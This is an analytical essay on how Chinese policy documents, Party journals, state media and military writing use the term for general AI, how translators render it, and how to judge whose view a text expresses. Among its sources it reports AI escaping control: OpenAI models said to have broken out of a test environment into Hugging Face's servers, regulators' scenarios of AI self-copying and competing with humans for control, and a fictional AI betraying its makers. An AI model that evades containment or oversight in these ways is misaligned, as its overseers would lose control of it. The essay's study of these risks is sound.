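The term appears once in the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, in a box that lists eight areas of basic theory. The first area is big data, and its last item is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) translates this item as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Chan translates it as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", and the Jamestown Foundation article translates the term there as "general artificial intelligence".

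Creemers and colleagues mistranslated 数学 as "data" when it means "mathematical". However, their "common" preserves a possibility that the other two versions lose. Chinese can string nouns together without marking which belongs to which, so 通用 may go with 人工智能 (mathematical models of general AI) or with the whole string (general mathematical models for AI). On the second reading, the item is about mathematics that works across many AI problems, not about general AI in any sense, and it would fit naturally at the end of a list on big data. Chan's version is the surprising one because Chan, a prominent defender of the general-purpose reading, wrote "AGI" here.

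A search of the 2017 plan for 通用人工智能 will also miss a bolder sentence that doesn't use the term. In a paragraph on hybrid intelligence, which combines people and machines, the planners want systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This is a research aim for hybrid systems, not a plan for AGI, but it is closer to the idea of AGI than the disputed clause.

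The second text is the readout of an ordinary Politburo meeting on the economy, held on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. It includes the clause 要重视通用人工智能发展, followed by short phrases on building an innovation ecosystem and guarding against risks. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates the clause as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence", and explains in a footnote that translators also use "AGI" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. Irene and Westgarth also use "general artificial intelligence" in their translation, but in the next sentence they switch to "AGI", remarking that this seemed to be the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi.

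The clause comes just after mentions of electric vehicles, charging stations and upgrades to the power grid. This suggests that the Politburo saw AI as a new industry to encourage, but such an industry could aim to build either AGI or general-purpose AI.

Two newspapers later defined the term. Chan relies on a *People's Daily* article whose title, 重视通用人工智能发展, repeats the Politburo's words. It divides AI into specialised AI, which completes particular tasks with particular algorithms, and general AI. Chan concludes that the Politburo meant general as opposed to specialised AI, not AGI as Americans understand it.

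The passage Chan quotes doesn't support this very well. Its author adds that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (强人工智能), an older name for AGI, and that it can reason from one case to another as a person does (像人一样). According to Heide, the other newspaper, the state-run *Economic Daily*, quoted the Politburo's statement and defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Hardly anyone would require a general-purpose tool to be autonomous and creative.

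However, the example in *People's Daily* is modest. The general AI it describes takes in text, images and speech, combines them, and recalls relevant experience when given a new task. By spring 2023, a reader could have thought that the better chatbots could nearly do this. The article does not mention economic upheaval or machines that surpass people, at least in the part that Chan quotes. The most likely explanation is that drafters who had just seen ChatGPT did not separate the two senses, because one Chinese term covered both and ChatGPT was a general-purpose product that looked like an early form of human-like intelligence.

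Chan's argument from the content of policies is stronger. Documents with "general AI" in their titles, mostly from local governments, offer the same support for computing, data, models and applications as other AI documents, and do not discuss a transformed society. This suggests that officials used the term loosely. But later in the essay, Chan argues that Beijing can't be hiding an interest in AGI because official texts "have talked about AGI or 通用人工智能 openly", citing the April 2023 readout and the *People's Daily* article. If these texts are about general-purpose AI, they can't also show that Beijing is open about AGI.

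The third text is the 15th Five-Year Plan. The national legislature passed it on 12 March 2026 and published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). A sentence in its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data encourages innovation in multimodal systems, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore general AI development path".

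Several English versions of the 15th Five-Year Plan are available. Liao's *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan* contains translated excerpts on technology and industry. EUCLERA, a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, produced a full English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is a bilingual edition translated by an AI tool. Shorter translations appear in commentaries, including *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (a 2026 special issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China) and Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

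| Translator | English version of the clause |
|---|---|
| Liao | explore pathways toward artificial general intelligence |
| AI Safety in China | exploring pathways towards AGI development |
| EUCLERA | actively exploring pathways towards general AI |
| Sinocism (machine) | explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence |
| Trivium China | explore development paths for general artificial intelligence |
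| Costigan, in DigiChina | exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI |

The translations also differ in their prepositions. "Toward" implies a destination that nobody has reached, while "for" would also suit a technology that already exists and needs a plan. The Chinese has no preposition there. EUCLERA's version adds "actively", which has no counterpart in the original. The plural is also the translators' choice, because 路径 can mean one path or several, but commentators have drawn conclusions from it. AI Safety in China reads it as a lack of confidence in any single trajectory. Trivium China reads "exploring" as a hedge, which suggests that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route.

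Planners use "explore" (探索) throughout this document to mark something as a trial, such as long-cycle research funding, offshore computing facilities or new kinds of smart gadgets. The verb is weaker than "build" or "accelerate", but we can't infer from it whether the drafters had doubts about scaling, or had ever discussed it.

The next sentence in the plan is the best clue to the clause's meaning and deserves more attention. It calls for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models (行业专用模型) to develop together. EUCLERA's translators rendered the same Chinese adjective, 通用, as "general" in "general AI" in the first sentence and as "general-purpose" in the second. A defender of the general-purpose reading can fairly ask why 通用 should change meaning from one sentence to the next.

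One answer is that the general-purpose reading makes the first sentence rather pointless, since there is no need to explore a path to general-purpose models that Chinese companies have sold for years. The second sentence treats those models as an existing product to develop further, so the general AI in the first sentence has to be something the planners don't think they have yet.

Costigan notes that the term appears in the five-year plan but not in the 2026 Government Work Report, which sets out the premier's programme for a single year. She infers that the term names a longer-term goal, which supports the same reading. The work report does cover AI agents and open-source models, so the term would have fitted there easily if it just meant versatile current models. Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" but a few lines later discusses the wisdom of "including AGI" in the plan, and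 "AGI" fits her argument better.

In EUCLERA's translation, the plan also includes an aim to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", in a box of science projects that covers new medicines and deep-space exploration too. This passage has had almost no attention, and Costigan writes that the "general AI" clause is as close as the plan gets to mentioning AGI. The phrase is hard to read as "general-purpose product", and the verb is "build". It is one line in a long list, and Chinese planners have long been interested in brain-inspired computing, which was already in the 2017 plan. Still, the line makes it harder to argue that they had only versatile software in mind.

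The 2026 clause probably refers to something like AGI, in the loose sense of machines that don't exist yet and would have broad, human-like ability. It contains no date, target, or claim about how such machines would affect the world. In the same DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo used "artificial general intelligence" without comment. That translation seems defensible as long as readers don't assume it implies Silicon Valley's timelines.

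The 2017 plan was a consequential national document and used the same six characters, so Trivium China's claim that the 2026 five-year plan was the first such document to mention AGI holds only if the term meant something else in 2017. That is quite possible given the big-data context, but Trivium China doesn't argue it. AI Safety in China is more careful, describing the clause as the first such appearance since the Politburo's in 2023 and warning that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily carry the connotations of the English one. The change in the term's position is more important. In 2017 it was the last item in a list of research topics, while in the 2026 plan it was the object of its own verb. A commenter in the forum thread noted that five-year plans usually feed into the promotion criteria for provincial chiefs.

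### How "general large models" became "AGI"

Matthew Johnson's October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation gives the Chinese beside most of its quotations, so readers can check his interpretation against the original. In several places, the Chinese phrase refers to something other than AGI, and Johnson introduces the term "AGI" in his next sentence.

| Text | Chinese phrase | Ordinary meaning | What Johnson makes of it |
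|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | 强泛化能力 | Strong ability to generalise | "Generalizable intelligence" as a policy horizon |
| April 2025 Politburo session | 新一代人工智能 | New-generation AI | A category that has included generalizable intelligence since 2017 |
| June 2025 industry ministry meeting | 通用大模型 | General-purpose large models | AGI at the core of industrial strategy |
| August 2025 AI Plus | 智能体 | AI agents | "Applied AGI" as a national benchmark |
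| August 2025 AI Plus | 智能原生企业 | AI-native companies | Companies "rooted in general intelligence" |

The first step matters most because the second depends on it. In machine learning, generalisation (泛化) is a model's ability to handle data it was not trained on. A spam filter that catches a new kind of scam is generalising. The phrase in the 2017 plan comes from a passage on machine-learning theory that also lists interpretable models as a goal. Almost every researcher in the field wants both, including those who think AGI is a fantasy. Johnson turns "AI that generalises well" into "generalizable intelligence" and treats this as part of what "new-generation AI" means, which would make any official's mention of new-generation AI a reference to AGI.

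Johnson's clearest error concerns the June 2025 meeting. The ministry told officials there to plan 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) and 行业专用大模型 (large models for particular industries) together. The contrast with industry-specific models shows that 通用 means "general-purpose" here. These general-purpose models are the kind that run chatbots, and the officials wanted them in factories. Johnson nevertheless comments that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". For AI Plus, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy, the article doesn't quote any phrase containing 通用人工智能, and Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the programme. Johnson's wording also becomes looser here, with "AGI-linked targets", "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI".

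Johnson's article also contradicts itself about 2017. Johnson first quotes the clause on mathematical models, which contains the term 通用人工智能, to show that AGI was a goal from the start, but later says that policy in 2017–2018 stopped short of using the term.

Johnson's argument can withstand some of this criticism. The strongest defense is that the label doesn't matter. Many people in the industry expect AGI to come from general-purpose large models through better training, more chips and more capable agents, so a state that promotes all of these is supporting a route to AGI, whatever its ministries call it. The article also omits evidence that would help its case. It describes April 2025 as the "next major intervention" after Xi's 2018 speech, skipping the April 2023 readout in which the Politburo used the Chinese term, which *People's Daily* then equated with strong AI. And five months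 after Johnson wrote that AGI was becoming explicit policy, the five-year plan included the term. Someone who had trusted the article would have been less surprised by this than someone who had trusted its critics.

This reply supports the forecast better than it supports the inference. A ministry that only wanted better factory software would also have ordered general-purpose models, agents and domestic chips, so the orders are about as likely whether or not anyone senior expects AGI. The April 2023 readout and the 2026 clause are better evidence, and an article based on them would have been shorter and more modest.

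### Safety, security and control

安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety (from accidents and malfunctions) and security (from enemies, thieves or political threats), so a translator has to choose one each time. Creemers and colleagues use "safe, reliable, and controllable" in one part of the 2017 plan and "secure and controllable" in another. In the DigiChina forum, Mei Danowski calls the information products that the 15th Five-Year Plan promotes "secure and reliable", then "safe and reliable" two paragraphs later. Danowski explains that the phrase is aimed at reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, so an American chip that works perfectly might still not count as 安全.

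Choosing between "safety" and "security" can affect how a whole document looks. The newsletter AI Safety in China announced that AI safety had entered a five-year plan for the first time, and translated one passage as "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". The translation is fair, but the only specific dangers the newsletter found in the plan were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. A cybersecurity newsletter could have translated the same passage with "security" and presented it as being about cybersecurity.

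The plan also has a phrase, 安全治理体系, that Sinocism's machine translation gives as "safety governance system". The sentence it appears in is about using AI to supervise markets and workplaces, respond to disasters, keep public order and police the internet, with people, "digital persons" and robots working together. To someone who follows AI policy, the English phrase sounds like almost the reverse, a system for governing the safety of AI.

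可控 (*kekong*) means "controllable" and, like the English word, doesn't specify who is in control. In the common phrase 自主可控, the controller is China. The phrase refers to chips and operating systems that the United States can't cut off. Martin Chorzempa, in the DigiChina forum, explains the "self-reliant, controllable" inputs in the new plan as ones that don't depend on the United States. Sinocism's edition uses "autonomous and controllable" for software and hardware, and Johnson's article uses the same words for a similar phrase in the April 2025 readout. In an article on AI, those words could be read as describing a machine that acts on its own but stays obedient, which is roughly what alignment researchers want. EUCLERA's "independent, controllable" is less likely to mislead.

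Without 自主 in front, 可控 is more ambiguous, and readers should check whether the text names who is in control. AI Safety in China reports that industry minister Li Lecheng singled out safety at a press conference in March 2026 and insisted that AI must "remain under the control of people". Four months later, Xi demanded that AI always be under human control. Both statements rule out the reading about dependence on foreign suppliers, but neither shows whether the danger is a machine that resists its operators or one that its operators neglect.

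### Official English and machine English

The Chinese government publishes its own English translations of many speeches aimed at foreigners, but these sometimes differ in meaning from the Chinese. Mokry tested official translations systematically in a study published in 2022, and summarises it in *What's Lost in Translation?*. Mokry compared selected passages from 91 speeches and policy documents on foreign policy, issued between 2013 and 2019, with their official translations, and sorted the differences into three types. Minor differences don't change the meaning, as when "international situation" becomes "world". Differences in degree make the same point more or less forcefully. Substantive differences change the meaning, often because something is missing. For example, the Chinese text of Xi's speech at the 2016 G20 summit included a detailed account of problems in the international environment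 that was missing from the English.

More than half of the documents contained at least one difference between the Chinese and English versions, and almost half contained a difference in degree or a substantive one. Mokry judged that 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences in degree changed the intentions that China was signalling. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version expressed more ambition that conflicted with existing international rules. The Chinese version of the report to the 2017 Party congress described China as speeding up the transformation of global governance, while the English version said China had encouraged its evolution.

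Discrepancies also varied by type of document. Every Party congress report in the sample had them, while most of the general secretary's domestic speeches had none. The sample wasn't about AI, so the percentages may not hold for AI texts. But Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 was a foreign-policy statement of much the same kind, and its official English version dropped the equal weight that the Chinese text gave to development and security.

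Official English translations are still useful for learning what Beijing is telling foreigners about AI, though the Chinese is the better source for what it is telling officials. Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, observes that Chinese foreign ministry statements are written more for a domestic audience than their translations are. The English may therefore be closer to what diplomats told their counterparts.

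Most of the texts in the dispute over AGI reach English readers through outsiders, who choose which texts to translate and how. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* examines 335 Chinese texts and their English versions in the archive run by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It argues that the selection of texts shapes the picture of China more than any systematic departure from the originals does. In the AGI debate, people keep referring to the 2023 *People's Daily* article partly because it has been translated.

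Machine translation helps with some of these problems because it does not omit paragraphs for diplomatic reasons. Mokry ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL and compared the results with the official English. The comparisons revealed every difference in degree and about 95% of the substantive differences with Google Translate and 97% with DeepL. The one substantive difference that both missed was a reference to China as a "great power" (大国), which the official English had reduced to "a country".

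Machines are less reliable when a word has several senses and the right one depends on how Chinese officials use it. In Sinocism's edition of the five-year plan, the government will "conduct demonstration and construction" of ultra-large computing clusters. The Chinese verb is 论证, which here means studying whether a project is feasible, and EUCLERA's translators have "feasibility studies". An analyst looking for signs of a state-run push for AGI would want to know which it is, because a decision to build the clusters would be much stronger evidence than a study. The same edition turns the maintenance of public order (社会治安管理) into "social security management", as if the police paid pensions. It also carries a notice that the text finally approved and published by Xinhua takes precedence, so it seems to follow a draft. (The clause on general AI is the same in the version published on 13 March.)

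People sometimes introduce mistakes that were not in the machine translation. The translation in the forum thread's original post cautiously used "general artificial intelligence", but the poster wrote "AGI" in the headline. A commenter then linked to an article arguing for "general-purpose", and the poster replied that this "certainly changes things". The same commenter later called the phrase ambiguous and advised against drawing a conclusion from a machine translation alone.

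### Deciding which sense a text has

The following checks will usually narrow down the term's meaning. The quick ones come first because they can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Find the clause in the final Chinese text and see which noun follows 通用. If it is 大模型 (large model), the text is about general-purpose models, and "AGI" is wrong. Only 通用人工智能, or a close variant such as "general intelligence", is ambiguous.
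2. Look for the English letters. An author who prints "AGI" beside the Chinese, as a *PLA Daily* article did, nearly always means AGI. Their absence shows little in a five-year plan, where foreign abbreviations are less at home than in a newspaper.
3. Look at the neighbouring terms. Industry-specific models (行业专用模型) suggest products. Strong AI, superintelligence, comparison with people or an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) suggest AGI. A contrast with specialised AI (专用人工智能) doesn't decide the matter, since both senses have it.
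4. Replace the term with "versatile models like today's" and see whether the sentence still makes sense. In an order to put general AI into hospitals it would. In the 2026 clause about exploring a path it makes much less.
5. Ask who issued the text and for what purpose. A research institute dedicated to general AI probably means AGI. A city's subsidy scheme may mean whatever local companies are selling.
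6. Look for a definition in texts that explain the first one, preferably from the same body and the same months. The *People's Daily* article of 2023 is useful for the Politburo's clause of that April, but less so for a plan drafted nearly three years later, after the models and the vocabulary had both changed.

If the sense is still unclear after all this, an analyst should translate the term as "general AI" and treat the clause as weaker evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose leaders who think AGI is feasible would approve a clause about it with probability 0.4, and leaders who don't would do so with probability 0.1. A clause that plainly meant AGI would then be four times as likely if the leaders thought AGI was feasible, and would raise the analyst's estimate that they do from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that either group might instead have used the same words about general-purpose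 AI, with probability 0.3. The wording would then have a probability of 0.7 if the leaders thought AGI was feasible and 0.4 if they didn't. That ratio is only 1.75, so the analyst's estimate should rise only to about 64%.

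## Party journals, state media and military writing: whose view is it?

Even when the meaning of a text is clear, a reader needs to know whose opinion it is. Speeches and plans come from the leadership, but most of the startling material is in a much larger and less authoritative body of journal articles, newspaper commentary and military essays. It includes a warning about human extinction and a general's essay on machines that people may be unable to control. Editors check all of this material against the Party's positions, so it shows what the Party allows people to publish but may show much less about what the leaders think.

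### Grading an article

An outlet's name can mislead. Besides the printed journal, *Qiushi* has a website with its own commentary and a sister journal, *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), which prints essays by academics. All three appear on the same web domain, so English-language accounts can easily introduce an essay from any of them with "*Qiushi* warns".

Editors often use a column heading or an introductory note to show how much weight an article has. In June 2026 the editors of *Red Flag Manuscripts* invited three experts to write about AI and offered the results, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), "for readers' reference" (供读者参考). Officials don't have to repeat material offered for reference. One of the experts, Yang Jianlei, argued that AI is no "digital life" and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. What *Qiushi* published in November would be hard to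 explain if his view were doctrine.

Reposting hides these signals, so it helps to find the page where an article first appeared. For example, Guangming, a state news site, puts a commentary from *People's Daily* and one from *Beijing Youth Daily*, a city newspaper, under the same heading, "a hundred schools of thought contend".

The byline also helps show whose view an article expresses. A named professor speaks mostly for himself, while a pen name usually means that a writing team or an institution produced the text. The best-known example is Ren Zhongping (任仲平) in *People's Daily*, which sounds like an abbreviation of "important *People's Daily* commentary". In July 2026 *Qiushi* ran *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), an essay about keeping technology a human tool, under the byline Wen Ping, which Sinocism's edition labels a "commentary pen name". A pen name raises an article's grade but makes its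 origins harder to trace, since nobody can look up what the writer has argued before.

It matters even more whether the author is explaining a decision or giving an opinion. Two days after Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, the *Qiushi* website's commentator published *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026). The title comes from Xi, who had compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and the commentator expands on the comparison for several paragraphs. Articles like this are useful because they show how officials are supposed to understand a speech. This one gives biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data as examples of AI's risks, but does not mention loss of control, which Xi had mentioned.

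In August, Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's international relations school, answered one of Xi's questions in the first person in a provincial Party journal (*作答人工智能发展的时代之问*, 2026). He thinks AI already reasons more rigorously than the strongest human brain, and he leaves open whether it will catch up in intuition, morality and feeling. His article isn't binding on anyone, and it makes a bolder claim about machine intelligence than any in the leadership's own texts.

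The last thing to check is whether the article addresses readers at home or abroad.

Four texts are especially useful for trying out this grading: an article on an "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*, an essay by state security minister Chen Yixin, a *People's Daily* dialogue with the scientist Zeng Yi, and an essay on AGI and war in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army.

| Text | Place | Author | Purpose | Main readers |
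|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Print journal, column on AI | Qing Yuan, possibly a pen name | Explains Xi's July speech, with additions | Officials |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Government outlet | A serving minister | Sets out security threats | Officials |
| *People's Daily*, January 2026 | Column of conversations with a staff commentator | A scientist and the commentator | Airs the scientist's opinion | The Chinese public, then foreigners |
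| *PLA Daily*, January 2025 | Page 7, military forum | Two military academics | Raises questions for discussion | Soldiers and officers |

### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), about the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. Most of it is routine. Qing Yuan quotes Xi's July speech, calls Xi's remarks the fundamental guide to the subject, and complains about export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. According to World Bank figures, a few developed countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

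The sentence that attracted attention is in a paragraph on cross-border dangers, which first lists deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then writes that, even more alarming, frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during a 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

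The usual translation of 智能爆发 is "intelligence explosion", which in English means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". That reading is reasonable because 爆发 is the ordinary word for a volcano erupting or a war breaking out, and technology writers also use it for a boom. Yang used it in June for the rise of deep learning, which did not involve AI improving itself.

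The context favours the stronger translation, though. In the preceding paragraph, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution (自我进化) and that traditional assessments can't predict the limits of their abilities. Both translations mention mismatched goals and a threat to human survival. They differ only in whether they imply that the author also has a runaway loop in mind.

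According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this sentence the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Two months earlier, Sheehan had told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching AGI, and that China's political leadership does not. The two remarks are compatible if, as some readers may suppose, the sentence expresses only the journal's own view.

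A good argument for that view is that Xi had not gone so far. His July speech mentions loss of control but neither an intelligence explosion nor extinction. The article explains a settled line, but its most quoted sentence goes beyond that line and so doesn't automatically have the same authority.

But Chinese regulators had described much the same scenario before, so the sentence was not just one editor's idea. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the history. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. A later expert commentary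 on the regulator's website referred to risks that threaten human survival and development.

Nearly everything in Qing Yuan's sentence had therefore already appeared in official texts. In November, Qing Yuan went further by claiming that frontier models *already* show signs of escaping constraints, rather than describing what future AI might do. The warning also moved from a regulator's technical documents to a journal that officials everywhere read for guidance.

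We can infer from the article that it is now acceptable to warn Party officials, in the Party's main theory journal, that AI might end humanity. This doesn't establish that Xi believes it, and the article gives officials no instruction to act on, since it does not call for slowing down. If the leadership adopts the warning, ministries and provincial newspapers will start repeating the words about human survival. In early December, less than three weeks after the article appeared, it was too soon to tell whether that would happen.

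### The security minister's essay

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and holds the highest office of any author in the table. His essay of 13 September 2026 came out just after researchers at the American company Anthropic warned that AI could wipe out humanity. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Chen's top concern was damage to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare", followed by cyberattacks that harvest personal information. He did not mention extinction. Thorbecke infers that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

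This may be true, but a security minister would probably have written the same list anyway, because his ministry hunts spies and foreign subversion. If the agriculture minister wrote about AI and put crop disease first, nobody would conclude that crop disease was Beijing's deepest worry about the technology. Chen's silence on extinction is a little more informative than most, since the subject was in the news that week. However, many people presumably work on a minister's essay, and Chen's staff may have drafted most of it before the Anthropic warnings.

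The Reuters report in The Straits Times covers a different part of the same essay, in which Chen warned that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Thorbecke focuses on social order, so someone who read only one of the two accounts would mistake part of the essay for its whole subject.

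The second passage is probably better evidence of what Chen believes. It names specific systems and a specific harm, and it implies that the minister, or whoever drafts for him, thinks the best American models are dangerous now. That supports the proposition that AI matters greatly to national power. It has little bearing on whether he expects AGI, because a hacking tool can be dangerous without being good at anything else.

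### A scientist in *People's Daily*

On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). It is a conversation between Peng Fei, a staff commentator, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

Zeng treats AGI and superintelligence as different kinds of thing. In the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he describes AGI as a widely useful information-processing tool that generalises well and approaches or reaches human intelligence. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect, and he expects it to be more like a living being, with its own consciousness. He doubts that today's main method of teaching models human values, which uses people's feedback on their answers, would work on such a system. He thinks it would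 ideally develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. Zeng wants an international institution to coordinate AI safety, and would rather slow down a bit than rush into an irreversible disaster.

Someone who holds Zeng's position could be enthusiastic about AGI but dread superintelligence. Sorting Chinese authors into those who are "AGI-pilled" and those who aren't makes that combination easy to miss.

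But these are Zeng's opinions. China Daily ran the piece in its "From the Press" section, with a note that the views don't necessarily represent the newspaper's. Such notes are routine on opinion pages, and this one covers only *China Daily*, so it can't show that the Party disagrees with Zeng or that *People's Daily* was distancing itself from his views. His own record is more useful. At a forum in Beijing that July, he said that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Because he gives the same warning in different venues, it tells us little about his hosts' views beyond their willingness to give him a platform.

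The invitation is still informative, because the editors of the Party's main newspaper chose superintelligence as a subject and printed a call to slow down. At the very least, they did not think the idea absurd or forbidden.

The Chinese and English versions differ on who should slow down. In the Chinese text, as 人民日报 (2026) printed it, Peng remarks that some developed countries are pursuing superintelligence at full speed. Zeng replies that the duty to prevent reckless development falls especially on "developed countries" with advanced technology. China officially calls itself a developing country. *China Daily* printed only excerpts from Zeng's answers, without Peng's questions, and there the duty falls on "those countries with advanced AI technologies", which include China. English readers therefore see Zeng asking China to show restraint along with other countries, when in the Chinese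 text he is asking mainly the rich ones. The translator may just have been tidying up, but an analyst citing the dialogue as a sign of China's readiness for mutual restraint should use the Chinese version.

### AGI in the army's newspaper

The military essay *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) has no translation problem because it uses the English letters "AGI", which an editor's note defines as human-level intelligence.

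Rong and Hu begin with the view that AI only improves existing weapons, as happened with cyberwarfare, which people somewhat overestimated. They think AGI is different because it would speed up scientific and technological progress itself. They also ask whether AGI would make war disappear. If wars start because leaders misjudge each other's strength, as the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued, better predictions should prevent some of them. But AGI is opaque and nobody has experience of using it, so it would create new uncertainty, and it could make leaders overconfident. If it favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first, which makes war more likely.

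Rong and Hu find a similar difficulty in deterrence. AGI weapons will frighten an enemy much less if people keep the authority to fire, but handing over that authority means machines decide who lives and dies. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and ask whether humans could really control a powerful AGI. Near the end, they tell readers to guard against an adversary's AGI surprise attack.

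Both authors work at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. The university trains the most senior commanders and reports directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Hu, who is well known in his field, held the rank of major general and designed the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi personally signed the order for one of his commendations. The essay's anonymous English translator stresses these credentials and concludes that by January 2025 people within the army's institutions were thinking of AGI as a profoundly abnormal technology. The translator adds that it seems wrong to assume that strategic thinking about AGI is absent from the uppermost levels in China.

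The conclusion about the army's institutions is sound if it means that two respected teachers of senior officers took AGI seriously and that the army's newspaper printed their thoughts. The remark about the uppermost levels needs more support. The essay appeared on page 7, in a long-running column on AI in warfare that had run more than 70 instalments by April 2023. The essay's section headings are questions, and in an afterword the editor Ye Chaoyang warns that people who think they have gone 90% of the way to advanced AI often find they have barely gone 10%. Editors present material for discussion in this way. We can't infer from Xi's signature on a commendation whether he shares Hu's views on AGI. Besides Blainey and Hinton, the essay relies on the popular historian Yuval Noah Harari, so it is partly a record of what its authors had been reading.

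The translator found no visible follow-up to the essay. In 2025 and 2026, military authors wrote about procurement, connecting command systems and deploying DeepSeek's models. The essay almost certainly didn't announce an official position, because other authors would have had to repeat it. The lack of follow-up is weaker evidence that interest in AGI has faded, since sensitive military thinking may continue in internal (*neibu*) papers.

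### What the media leave out

Omissions can be informative too, but it is hard to find out who made them. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Chinese spies steal an American company's model in the scenario, and in one ending Chinese AI betrays its makers.

Researchers who collected nine Chinese items about the scenario, mostly from its first few days, found that many left out China's role. The most prominent was an article by the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), which also ran on Sina Finance, a large commercial site, and on The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai. Its timeline omitted China but included AGI in July 2027 and said that by December humans had only a few months left to control their own future. Someone also posted a video on Bilibili with the first 46 minutes of a three-hour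 interview with two of the scenario's authors, which ended before the sections on misalignment and the race with China.

Less prominent authors left out less of the scenario. People argued freely about the race and chip controls in a thread with about 155,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The most faithful summary, which had 24 views, included Taiwan and stolen models and presented the scenario as science fiction.

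In most of these cases, authors and editors seem to have been nervous about China's role in the story, but few minded telling readers that machines might take over the world in two years. (The Bilibili excerpt is an exception because its missing part also covers misalignment, though the uploader may just have stopped early.) This suggests that superintelligence was an acceptable subject in April 2025, which makes censorship a less likely explanation for its absence from a leader's speech.

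It does not show what the leaders thought. The Xinzhiyuan timeline could reflect a cautious author, an editor, a publisher's rule or an order from above, and the researchers warned against reading too much into that single case. Several items also gave the length of the 71-page report as 76 pages. Their writers had probably copied from one another, so the nine items represent fewer than nine separate decisions about what to omit.

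The same researchers proposed monitoring censorship over time. If the leaders came to regard AGI as an urgent matter of national security, they might block more foreign forecasts, permit a narrower range of opinion, and issue official messages about China's own ambitions. Such changes would be worth noticing, but their absence is much weaker evidence. The *AI 2027* website stayed accessible in China without special software, but Chinese censors care most about material that could mobilise crowds. Few people were reading about the scenario, so censors could have ignored it whatever the Politburo thought of AGI.

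### Belief, diplomacy or a case for control

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Chinese commentators responded quickly. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"* (2026) appeared on the *Qiushi* website five days after the website's own commentator had explained AI risk without mentioning loss of control. Zhong's article explains how a system could do great harm without malice by pursuing a single goal, and cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely. It also reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, disagrees, but notes that more and more people consider the risk real. It blames America's market-led approach for the accident and recommends Xi's four proposals to the world.

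In *People's Daily*, Meng Fanzhe drew a different lesson from the same incident in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026). Safety guardrails had stopped closed models from helping to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. For Meng, this showed the value of open-source AI, which China promotes.

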